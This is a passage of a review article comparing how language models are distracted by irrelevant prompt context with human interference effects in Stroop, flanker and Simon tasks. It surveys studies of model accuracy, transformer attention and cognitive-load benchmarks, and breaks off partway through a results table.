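# Distraction by irrelevant context in language models, compared with human cognitive control

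## What psychologists mean by interference and control, and how a language model reads its prompt

A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. Distraction by irrelevant context is the drop in its accuracy when a prompt contains material that has no bearing on the question. Psychologists have studied a similar weakness in people for more than ninety years. They call the material a person has to ignore a distractor, and the resulting loss of speed or accuracy interference. Cognitive control refers to the processes that keep behaviour directed at the current goal when habit or a distractor favours another response. If language models fail in the way people do, psychologists' findings could help predict which prompts will cause errors and suggest remedies. Those remedies may not work if the resemblance is only superficial, because models may lack the processes they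 target.

The standard example of interference is named after Stroop, whose 1935 paper *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* traced the subject to physiologists working before 1890. A person sees the word RED printed in blue ink and has to name the ink color. Most people correctly say "blue", but they take longer and make more mistakes than when RED is printed in red ink.

Suppose a language model is asked, "Anna has five apples and buys three more. Her brother is twelve years old. How many apples does Anna have?" The answer is eight, and the brother's age is irrelevant, but irrelevant details like this make models answer wrongly more often. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) credits Shi and colleagues (2023) with documenting this effect.

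In both cases, the rest of the input is enough to determine the answer, and the extra material changes performance even though it is useless for the task. But the cases differ at least as much as they resemble each other. The word RED is a competing answer, and the person reads it out of years of habit, whereas no one asked for the brother's age. The person knows from the instructions what to ignore, while the model usually has to work that out as part of its task. The extra material mostly makes the person slower and the model less accurate.

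### Three laboratory tasks

Most of the human evidence comes from the Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks. In each, a person responds to one feature of a display and ignores another. In the Stroop task, the person reports the ink colour of a colour word, aloud or by key press. In the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974, the person responds to a target in the middle and ignores its neighbours. In the arrow version, the correct response to < < > < < is the right-hand key, although four of the five arrows point left.

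In the Simon task, the distractor is the stimulus's location. For example, people might press the left key for the letter H and the right key for S. They are slower to press the left key when the H appears on the right side of the screen. *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks* describes the early version, which used sound. Listeners heard the word "left" or "right" in one ear and pressed the key that the word named, regardless of which ear they heard it in.

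On a congruent trial the distractor indicates the same response as the target, and on an incongruent trial it indicates a different one. Many experiments add neutral trials, on which the distractor doesn't indicate any of the responses. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) used a Stroop task with four colours and four keys. Each participant saw 240 trials of each type, and the neutral words were "lot", "ship", "cross" and "advice".

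The distractors interfere for different reasons. *Response Requirements Shape the Spatial Coding of Location-Specific Adjustments to Conflict Frequency* attributes conflict in the Stroop and Simon tasks to highly overlearned, possibly hard-wired, links between the distractor and a response. Flanking letters interfere through a rule set up by the task itself, since an H means "left" only because the experimenter said so a few minutes earlier. A language model could plausibly be distracted through both kinds of link, those formed in training and those the prompt has just established.

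### The congruency effect and its usual size

The congruency effect is the difference in performance between congruent and incongruent trials. For accuracy, researchers subtract the incongruent score from the congruent score. For response times, they subtract the congruent time from the incongruent time, as Erb, Morrison and Nicholson-Brown (2025) do in *Moving beyond button presses to enhance the reliability of congruency tasks*, so that a positive number means worse performance on incongruent trials for both measures.

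*Language athletes*, a study of more than 200 people, reports average response times on a flanker task and an English Stroop task. Flanker responses took 428 milliseconds on congruent trials and 467 on incongruent ones, a congruency effect of 39 milliseconds. Neutral flanker trials took 426 milliseconds, practically the same as congruent ones, so the whole effect came from slower responses on incongruent trials. On the Stroop task, the congruent and incongruent times were 718 and 805 milliseconds, an effect of 87. Neutral words took 752 milliseconds, so a matching word sped up responses by 34 milliseconds and a clashing word slowed them by 53. A congruency effect can therefore overstate interference, because it also includes any speedup from a matching distractor.

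These values are typical. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) reanalysed 24 data sets in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* and found average effects of 12 to 116 milliseconds for Stroop tasks, 17 to 102 for Simon tasks and 2 to 61 for flanker tasks. The median effect was 60 milliseconds. Response times vary far more from trial to trial, with a typical standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds, so each person has to do the task hundreds of times.

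People make few errors on flanker and Simon tasks. In *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing*, adults aged 18 to 35 averaged 96.7% correct on a flanker task and 95.1% on a Simon task, with half the trials incongruent. These averages combine congruent and incongruent trials, but they limit how large the accuracy gap between the two could be. If every error fell on an incongruent trial, the gap would be about 7 points in the flanker task and about 10 in the Simon task, and the true gaps are presumably smaller.

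The average congruency effect also doesn't show how the effect changes with response speed. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* (Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that sort responses from fast to slow and compute the effect at each speed. In the Stroop and flanker tasks, the effect grows as responses get slower. In the usual Simon task, it shrinks and may reverse among the slowest responses. Accuracy on incongruent trials is lowest among the fastest responses and then rises, while accuracy on congruent trials stays high at all speeds. Any account of human interference has to reproduce these patterns as well as the average effect.

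### Automatic and controlled processing

The usual explanation is that people process a stimulus along two routes at once. A controlled route handles the relevant feature as instructed, while an automatic route handles the irrelevant feature whether or not the person wants it to. Activation from the two routes combines, so people respond quickly when the routes agree and slowly or wrongly when they don't. Practice is one of the main reasons processing becomes automatic, and adults have had far more practice reading words than naming ink colors.

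The diffusion model for conflict tasks, the subject of the review by Janczyk and colleagues, turns this into an equation. With the model's shape parameter fixed at 2, a frequent simplification, the evidence for the correct response at time t is

X(t) = μt ± A(t/τ)e^(1 − t/τ) + σB(t).

The term μt is the controlled route, which gathers evidence at a steady rate μ. The middle term is the automatic route, a pulse that climbs to height A at time τ and then fades. Its sign is plus on congruent trials and minus on incongruent ones. B(t) is random noise with strength σ. The person responds correctly when X(t) reaches an upper boundary and makes an error when it reaches a lower one. A response made while the pulse is near its peak is most likely to be wrong, which reproduces the fast errors, and moving the peak earlier or later helps to reproduce the different curves of the three tasks. The pulse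 may fade because the activation decays or because the person actively suppresses it, and the equation is consistent with both explanations.

An older model makes the role of control more concrete. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, describe the network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built in 1990, with one pathway for words and one for colours. Both lead to the same response units. Practice has made the word pathway stronger: in the version that Blais and colleagues ran, its last connection had a weight of 3.3, against 1.8 for colours. Left to itself, such a network would read the word on every trial. What prevents this is a set of task units, which represent the instruction and strengthen the pathway it calls for. Control in this model works by boosting the relevant signal. Taking attention away from the word altogether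 still leaves a Stroop effect, because some word activation gets through regardless. (Conflict monitoring, a later theory, adds a mechanism that adjusts the strength of the task units.)

### How a transformer reads a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into later ones, and other components process each token's vector separately. The model then uses the last token's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

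A head does its copying according to one formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

For every token, the head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token. The head multiplies a token's query by the key of each token it may read, which gives a matching score for each pair. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them from growing just because the vectors are longer. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

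The softmax gives every readable token some weight, because powers of e are never zero. The total weight is fixed, so what one token gains the others lose. Suppose the token that carries the needed fact scores 4 and every irrelevant token scores 0. With 12 irrelevant tokens, the useful one receives 82% of the weight. With 100, it receives 35%, and irrelevant text supplies most of the average even though the scores haven't changed. To keep its share against ten times as many irrelevant tokens, the useful token would need a score about 2.3 higher. Training does produce larger gaps in score than this, but no finite gap reduces the irrelevant tokens' share to exactly zero.

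Kukreja and colleagues observed such a shift in real models. When the question stood alone, the heads they singled out attended to it and to a marker at the start of the text. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence, some of that attention moved to it. A distractor that receives attention weight does not necessarily harm the answer, because its value vector may contribute almost nothing and later layers can offset its effect on earlier ones.

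Psychologists and machine-learning researchers therefore use "attention" to mean different things. In psychology, a person who selectively attends to the ink has succeeded in favouring it over the word. In a transformer, attention is an averaging operation that every head performs at every position, and it is working correctly even when a head puts all its weight on a distractor. The closer counterpart to selective attention is whatever makes the weights favour relevant tokens. Transformers also lack separate task units like those in the 1990 network. The instruction arrives as tokens in the same sequence as the distractor and has to act through the same heads.

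A single pass through a language model's layers has no equivalent of human reaction time. Every prompt goes through the same number of layers, so two prompts of equal length get the same amount of computation whether the distractor agrees with the target or conflicts with it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy, or the change in the score or probability of the right answer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses more computation on some questions than on others, and the length of that reasoning is the closest equivalent to reaction time.

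Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, gave conflict tasks to 47 models that take images as well as text. They used a different substitute for human processing time, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. The analogy is loose because a person who takes longer still has the same knowledge, while a larger model is a separate system that may have learned different things.

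### Five kinds of context

In human experiments, researchers control exactly how the distractor relates to the answer. Prompts mix many kinds of relation, so studies of "context" are hard to compare unless they separate these relations. Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five classes: golden (helpful), counterfactual (contradicting), related, irrelevant and random. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and they report how much each class changes the score of the correct next token, "Berlin".

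| Kind of context | Relation to the question | Example | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Contains the correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Contradicting | Asserts a competing answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related | States the same relation for something else | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | A coherent statement from an unrelated domain | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
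| Random | An arbitrary word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

A longer irrelevant sentence, "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently", lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.3. If the scores of all other tokens did not change, that would cut the odds of "Berlin" against any one of them about tenfold. The drop is close to the −2.6 of the flat contradiction, but the contradiction does more damage because it can also be expected to raise the score of "Munich", which this column does not record. The related sentence helped even though it contains the name of a wrong capital. Kukreja and colleagues attribute the benefit to its form, which works as a demonstration of the task. All of these numbers come from one example sentence, so they illustrate the classes but are weak evidence of how large the effects typically are.

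Contradicting context resembles an incongruent trial in the human tasks, and helpful context resembles a congruent one. Irrelevant context resembles the word "ship" in blue ink, which psychologists use as a neutral baseline. Research on models often treats irrelevant context as the harmful condition and compares it with the question alone. The equivalent human measure would be the difference in performance between naming the ink color of "ship" and naming a plain patch of blue. A Stroop effect computed from congruent and incongruent trials doesn't include that difference, so it isn't equivalent to a model's drop in performance from irrelevant text.

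Some distracting material doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. An outdated fact contradicts the current one but was once correct, and psychologists call its effect on memory proactive interference. An attacker may also plant an instruction that contains nothing about the answer and is meant to replace the task.

### Five grades of carry-over

"Language models show a Stroop effect" could mean several things, from a shared tendency to a shared cause. Five grades of carry-over from people to models keep these apart:

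- Same direction: the distractor that hurts people also hurts the model. In people the direction is remarkably dependable. Hedge and colleagues note that the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt of Many Labs 3, a project that repeated experiments across many laboratories, and Rouder and colleagues think it safe to assume that nobody is truly faster on incongruent trials.
- Same size: the loss is comparable once both sides use the same measure. The flanker and Stroop effects in *Language athletes* lengthened responses by about 9% and 12%, and no formula converts that into wrong answers. Accuracy has to be set against accuracy, and there people without severe time pressure lose only a few points.
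- Same errors: the wrong answers are of the same type. A person who fails on RED in blue ink may say "red", which is an intrusion from the distractor, or "green", which is not. In the apple problem, an answer of 20 shows that the brother's age got into the sum, and an answer of 7 does not. Scoring answers only as right or wrong throws this evidence away.
- Same response to manipulations: whatever enlarges or shrinks the effect in people does so in the model. The Stroop effect grows, for instance, when a larger proportion of trials is congruent. Some changes should also make no difference. Janczyk and colleagues cite flanker and Simon experiments in which varying the colour saturation of the target changed overall response times by about 50 milliseconds and left the congruency effect almost as it was.
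- Same mechanism: the effect arises in the same way inside. For the two-pathway account, this would require a strong habitual route, a weaker relevant one, and something representing the task that shifts the balance between them.

The grades get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a model can meet a later one without meeting every earlier one. For example, it might work by the same kind of competition as a person but lose far more accuracy because its habits are stronger.

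Behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism even when comparing people with other people. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* fitted the diffusion model for conflict tasks to data from people who had each done several such tasks. If the tasks drew on one shared ability to handle conflict, a person with a small automatic pulse in one task should tend to have a small pulse in another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.04 for both the height and the timing of the pulse. The correlation was 0.32 for general processing speed and 0.54 for caution.

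Simulations in the same study show that a correlation between interference effects in two tasks is not a reliable sign that the tasks share a conflict process. When the researchers simulated 2,000 participants whose conflict processes were unrelated across the two tasks but whose speed and caution were similar, the interference effects still correlated, sometimes more strongly than when the conflict processes were shared. The effects could also be uncorrelated even when the timing of the pulse correlated at 0.7 across the tasks.

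The near-zero correlations may reflect poor measurement rather than separate mechanisms for each task. The fitting procedure recovered the timing parameter poorly outside the Simon tasks, and Rouder and colleagues calculate that noise in typical experiments cuts a true correlation to less than half its size. Researchers can test for shared mechanisms more directly in language models by using activation patching, in which they replace some of a model's internal values with those from another run and see whether the answer changes.

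## Stroop and flanker tests given to language models

Researchers have given Stroop and flanker tasks to dozens of language models. On average, conflicting distractors lower accuracy, as they do in people, but the size of the loss often differs greatly. Models that answer almost perfectly on congruent trials can drop to 50% or less on incongruent ones, where people lose a few percentage points. Some researchers conclude that transformers lack cognitive control. But a model can also fail these tests because it misunderstood the instructions or misread an image, and the studies vary in how well they rule out such explanations.

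### Naming the colours of words in images

*Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan (PNAS Nexus, June 2026), describes the test closest to the original laboratory Stroop task. The three had already reported the main experiment's central result in an abstract posted on 22 January 2025 (Patel, Wang and Fan 2025, *Supplementary Materials*). They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images showing between one and forty words, and told the models either to read the words or to name the colours of the lettering. According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, the lists came in five versions: matching colours, clashing colours, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

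GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read words almost perfectly at every list length, and they named colours very well when word and colour matched. When the two clashed, accuracy dropped slightly in short lists and sharply in long ones. EurekAlert!'s press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was 91% for 5 words, 57% for 10 and 15% for 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives 22% for 20 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% of the colours correctly in lists of 20 words and 24% in lists of 40. People stay around 95% accurate, even in sessions of up to an hour.

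GPT-4o got roughly the same number of colours right at every length: 4.6 out of 5, 5.7 out of 10, 4.4 out of 20 and 6 out of 40. This would happen if it named the first five or so colours and then started reading the words instead. Scoring the errors by their position in the list would test this. Claude's count fell from about 15 out of 20 to about 10 out of 40, so the longer list must also have made it miss some colours that it would have got right in a shorter one.

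In the mixed lists, accuracy on the clashing words dropped to nearly 0%. Random guessing would sometimes give the right colour, so the errors were systematic. A model that read every word instead of naming its colour would produce this pattern, getting every matching item right and every clashing item wrong. The Stroop effect also grows in people when matching words are common, but by much less.

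Some older models strongly favour the written word over its ink colour, even when the image contains only one word. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, wrote ten colour words in ten ink colours, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. They asked open models, "What color is the word in this image?" On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never named the ink and InstructBLIP named it 28.9% of the time. LLaVA was the only model to name the ink more often than the word, and it did so on 54.4% of the images. The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous question, so some of these "errors" are reasonable under a different reading of it.

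### The same tasks in text

Most models in these studies take only text, so researchers have to rewrite the tasks. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks and gave them to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. In the Stroop version, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to report the label and ignore the word. In the flanker version, it has to report the direction of the middle arrow in a row. The human scores come from about 520 people who did the ordinary versions of both tasks.

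| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop accuracy, congruent trials | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Stroop accuracy, incongruent trials | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Incongruent Stroop trials answered with the word | 37.6% | 4.2% |
| Increase in flanker errors on incongruent trials | 12.5 points | 5.9 points |

The Stroop congruency effect was about 37 points in models and 5 in people. The most common error for both was answering with the word itself, which accounted for about 84% of the models' wrong answers and 56% of people's. All 23 model families made this error more often than people did, so a few bad models do not explain the result.

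The flanker result is less clear. The models' congruency effect was on average 6.5 points larger than the human one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.6 to 13.7, so the true difference could be zero. The models' average effect of 12.5 points also combines models with severe interference and models that could not do the task. Only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance on congruent trials, where every arrow points the same way. Among those 18, conflicting arrows raised errors by about 38 points, so the other 36 must have shown almost no congruency effect. A model that guesses or always gives the same answer would show none, because its accuracy does not depend on whether the arrows agree.

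*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used letters instead of arrows. X and C call for one response and B and V for the other, and the model must respond to the middle letter of a string such as B B C B B. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), describes 32 such strings of 5 to 11 letters, each with 30 prompt variants. The researchers tested six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was nearly perfect on congruent strings but 40–60% on incongruent ones, where people score 93–96%.

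A model can answer congruent strings correctly without finding the middle letter, because every letter in them has the same correct response. A model that picked one letter at random from a five-letter string would get all the congruent strings right and 20% of the incongruent ones. The six models did better than this on the incongruent strings, so they gave the middle letter some priority over its neighbours, but far too little to answer them reliably.

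The same models did extremely well on memory tests. They repeated lists of 50 digits almost without error, while people manage about 7. In the operation span task, which alternates sums with items to remember, they recalled 92–99% of the items, compared with roughly 53% for people. De Langis and colleagues therefore attribute the models' weakness to control rather than memory. However, a person has to remember the digits after they disappear, whereas a model can copy them from its prompt. The difference in scores partly reflects how easily transformers copy text, so Hou and colleagues don't treat their own span scores as measures of capacity.

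The models also did badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a person works out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, shape or colour, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. The six models sorted 12–32% correctly with instructions like those people receive, and no more than 52% with hints about strategy. In the 2025 version of the study, models followed the previous rule on 31–50% of cards, but in the 2026 version they did so on only 2–9%, so it remains unclear whether the models keep following an old rule or never find one.

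### Whether the models understood the task

A low score is evidence of weak control only if the model was doing the task the experimenters intended. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised this objection using the n-back task, in which the model sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. Gong and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 did poorly at two and three steps, and concluded that it had a working memory limit of about three items, much like that of people. Hu and Lewis had each model name the earlier letter as well as judge the match, so they could tell from the letter it named which task it was actually doing.

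Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model, retrieved the correct letter on only 9% of steps in the 2-back task, but its answers throughout the sequence were almost perfect for a 1-back task. In a separate test with practice sequences and immediate feedback, it failed to get two answers in a row right in ten attempts. If a person had answered this way, an experimenter would have gone over the instructions again before drawing any conclusion about memory. Gemma 2 27B started with the correct task and drifted into 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved 99% of the letters from two steps back and still retrieved 57% from ten steps back.

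Misunderstanding the task could also explain many Stroop errors. Someone who thought the task was to read the word would be right on every congruent trial and would wrongly give the word on every incongruent one. Hou and colleagues repeated their comparison with only the 51 models that scored above chance on congruent Stroop trials, and the gap between models and people remained. But they acknowledge that a model can pass this check by reading the word, so the check does not rule out a misunderstanding.

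The wording of the instruction can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Teker and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B the same images with different instructions, and its accuracy at naming the ink color ranged from 24% to 97%. The worst instruction began with "Ink color only", and the best asked, "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" In a separate comparison, the model scored 31.1% when told to ignore the written word and 60.0% when asked a shorter question that did not mention the word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may draw attention to it, and that specific, unambiguous prompts work best. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with their data, because "State the ink color of the letters" is at least as specific as the best prompt and scored 37%.

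The 97% result shows that this model can identify and report the colour despite the conflicting word, so its failures under other prompts do not reflect a fixed inability. But a person who has understood the Stroop task does not start reading the words because the experimenter rephrases the question. Depending this heavily on phrasing is a weakness, even if the model's difficulty is in working out the task from the instructions rather than in suppressing the word.

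Language models may struggle with the flanker task because they have trouble finding the middle letter, a possibility De Langis and colleagues raise in the 2025 version of their paper. Their later results with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, offer some support for this. Reasoning raised accuracy on incongruent strings from 47.1% to 91.0% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 63.8% to 98.5% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reasoning was just as long for congruent strings, and one passage was about whether the "middle" letter might be the third in the sequence rather than the one in the exact centre. If the extra steps had gone into resolving conflict between the middle letter and its flankers, the reasoning would probably have been longer for incongruent strings. Neutral flankers, which call for neither response, could separate the two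 explanations because they remove the conflict but leave the middle just as hard to find.

GPT-4o followed the same kind of instruction with 91% accuracy when the list had five words, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what Patel and colleagues found. The model's decline looks more like Gemma's drift. Psychologists consider keeping an instruction in mind part of cognitive control, so drift would support the claim that control is weak. But the drift may have a cause that people do not share. A model's earlier answers become part of its input, and when Hu and Lewis filled Gemma's history with 1-back answers, its later answers shifted further towards 1-back. Similarly, a model that has named a few words by mistake may then treat those answers as a demonstration of the task.

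### Written labels, image reading and keeping place in a list

Replacing ink colour with a written label removes much of what makes the Stroop task hard for people, who have had more practice reading words than naming colours. In Hou and colleagues' text version, the target and the distractor are both written words, and the model has to select the right one. Nobody has given this version to people, so the 32-point difference between the models' congruency effect and the human one reflects differences in both the test-takers and the tests. It is good evidence that models often report the wrong one of two labelled items, but weaker evidence about automatic reading.

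Image tests preserve the ink colour, but a model might fail them because it cannot see colours well. The strings of X are the important control for this. Patel told Dolan that the models named the colours of these strings almost perfectly, so they could see the colours, keep their place in the list and give one answer per item. Words that match their ink colour could not have shown this, because a model can get them right by reading. Dolan also reports that when the models failed, they read the words instead of naming the colours. If they had confused one item with the next, their answers would have been a mixture of colours from elsewhere in the list.

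The problem may still begin in the part of the model that encodes the image. Teker and colleagues tested CLIP, a version of which LLaVA uses to process images. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. On incongruent images, it matched the picture to the caption with the correct word 97.8% of the time, but to the caption with the correct ink colour only about 20% of the time. After the researchers scrambled the letters into nonwords, about 78% of its choices matched the ink, so CLIP can register colour, but a readable colour word outweighs it.

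The vectors show the same imbalance. The change in an image's vector that turns one colour word into another was about twice as large as the change that turns one ink colour into another. When the researchers edited the vectors along these directions, the word edit moved CLIP towards the new colour in every case, but the ink edit did so in 36.7% of cases. CLIP favoured the word even when it had no meaning. When the researchers printed "zarp" in coloured ink and added it to the possible answers, CLIP chose it as the ink colour every time.

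A chat model with such an encoder receives a strong signal for the word and a faint one for the colour, so it could name the word instead of the colour even if its later layers handled conflict well. The resemblance to people could still be real, because the colour pathway is also the weaker one in the 1990 network that models the human effect. But people almost always compensate for the weaker pathway, which slows their response by a fraction of a second.

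### Whether the transformer design is to blame

Patel and colleagues' 2026 abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes transformer attention in general as fundamentally limited in resolving conflict over long contexts and unable to raise control as interference increases. Patel told Dolan that a transformer can impose only a "soft constraint" on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one. Softmax does impose only a soft constraint, but a soft constraint can be enough if it is strong. The 1990 network also imposes only a soft constraint, since its task units never shut off the word pathway completely.

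Results for larger models, which are also transformers, are further evidence against a limit built into the transformer design. Among the nine models in *CogBattery* with at least 27 billion parameters, the Stroop congruency effect exceeded the human one by 4.3 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2, and only three of the nine showed a larger effect than people did. The nine models gave the word as their answer 8.9 points more often than people did, compared with 33 points for the whole panel. However, nine models is a small sample, and a statistical analysis of all 54 models found no reliable decline in interference with size. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found that the behaviour of 12 of 13 models was consistent with raising control when it is needed.

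Patel makes a narrower claim in conversation with Dolan. He expects that more training data would let language models handle longer lists, but he thinks they would be learning a skill for one task, whereas people can apply control to tasks they have never practised. He may be right, but a Stroop test alone cannot show it. That would require testing models on a range of unfamiliar conflict tasks and finding that they improve only on those that resemble their training.

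In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran smaller tests on three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. EurekAlert! describes the results as similar to those for the older models, and TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could write and run code that solved the task perfectly. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, much like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. Excluding such solutions is reasonable when measuring how well a model suppresses reading, but it matters less to someone who only wants the right colours.

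Nobody seems to have published Stroop or flanker results for the leading models of late 2026. The October 2026 study by Teker and colleagues tested models from 2021 to 2025, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. Larger size, step-by-step reasoning and better wording each came with much higher scores in at least one of these studies, so the human-sized losses in some large open models may be a better guide to current systems than the average of all 54. The long mixed lists are the hardest test so far and the most worth repeating.

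### Whether control is a single ability

To say that someone has weak executive control is to assume that one ability underlies performance on several tasks. Psychologists have had trouble showing this even in people, partly because the tasks are poor at telling people apart. Hedge and colleagues explain the problem in *The reliability paradox*. For ranking people, a test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between them:

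reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Suppose people's true Stroop effects have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and each person's response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. With 100 trials of each type, the measurement error in one person's effect has a standard deviation of 200 × √(2/100), or about 28 milliseconds. The reliability is then 400/(400 + 800), or 0.33. Two such tests would correlate at only 0.33 even if they measured the same ability. Using 240 trials of each type would raise the reliability to about 0.55.

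Stroop and flanker tasks became popular because nearly everyone shows their effects to a similar degree. This consistency makes the experiments dependable but leaves little true variance for ranking people. Hedge and colleagues tested people twice on seven classic tasks, including Stroop and flanker, and found reliabilities ranging from 0 to 0.82.

Low reliability could hide a single underlying ability, but correcting for it has not revealed one. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* reanalysed Stroop, flanker, Simon and similar tasks from three earlier projects and reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation* found no correlation between people's scores on a Stroop test and on the Trail Making Test, another common measure of attention. Other researchers have turned to more reliable tasks,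 such as Stroop Squared, which *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* used. In this task, the person looks at the colour of one word and picks the response word that names it, ignoring the response word's own colour.

Hou and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups by the ability each is supposed to measure, with Stroop, flanker and go/no-go (a test of withholding responses) together under cognitive control. If the groups reflect real abilities in models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining one, beyond what its general performance predicts. The researchers tested this on model families they had not used to fit the predictions. Adding the group scores reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Of all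 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well.

Noise is a less convincing explanation here than in people, because the models' scores had a reliability of 0.87 or higher on every task except a wagering task. Hou and colleagues also simulated models whose tasks were grouped about as strongly as in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, the intended grouping did at least as well as 95% of the random groupings, so the test could usually have detected grouping of that strength. But the test used overall accuracy, which combines congruent and incongruent trials, so it does not show whether the congruency effects have a common source.

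In people, scores on tasks within a group correlated more strongly than scores on tasks from different groups, by 0.16 on average. In models the difference was −0.02, but the gap between the two figures is too uncertain to prove that people and models differ. The models' scores shared a broad dimension that accounted for 39% of their variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This may be why Stroop accuracy correlated at 0.44 with digit span in models, but at only 0.06 in people. A high Stroop score therefore partly reflects a model's size and general capability, and is not good evidence that the model will resist distractors in a different task.

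## Which distractors do the most harm

Distractors differ in how closely they resemble the target, how plausible they are as part of the answer, how many there are and where they appear. If models are distracted in the way people are, changing one of these properties should move the harm in the same direction for both. Most of the human evidence comes from lessons, memory tests and visual displays, while most of the model evidence comes from arithmetic word problems.

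### One word problem in three versions

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) introduced CogLoadBench, a set of tests that change only how a problem is presented. In one of its word problems, Julia starts with 195 scones. She shares 5 packs of 7 scones each, someone returns 23, and 5 go missing. How many scones does she have now? The answer is 195 − 35 + 23 − 5 = 178 in all three versions below.

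| Version | Added text | Answers that would reveal an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Irrelevant | Gavin begins with 160 catches, earns 74, gives away 13 and collects another 25. | 246, the number of catches |
| Competing | Julia has 179 cookies, stocks up with 80, gets rid of 34 and gets 33 back. | 258, the number of cookies, or 144, if the 34 cookies come off the scones |

Gavin's catches differ from the scones in owner, object and setting. The cookies have the same owner as the scones and come from the same kitchen, so only the word "scones" in the question shows which numbers to use.

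Each CogLoadBench prompt contains several problems of one type, then repeats the target question and instructs the model to answer only that one. The types include word problems, chains and analogies. In a chain, one made-up substance turns into another over five steps, and the model has to name the first. In the analogies, pairs of names carry codes, such as "nevada : ho" and "las vegas : !ho". The model has to work out the rule (here, put an exclamation mark in front) and apply it to a new pair.

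Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 base problems for each comparison. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent, with standard errors of at most 2.4 points. Unless a row is labeled otherwise, each prompt contained ten word problems, ten chains or five analogies, including the target.

| Change in presentation | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
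|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem in the prompt to 10 | 89.3 → 87.8 | 93.3 → 93.8 | 75.5 → 41.9 |
| From 1 problem to 20 | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| From 1 problem to 50 | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | Not tested |
| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Adding a second task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 | 97.2 → 95.9 | 45.0 → 38.5 |
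| Adding a second task: count a word | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
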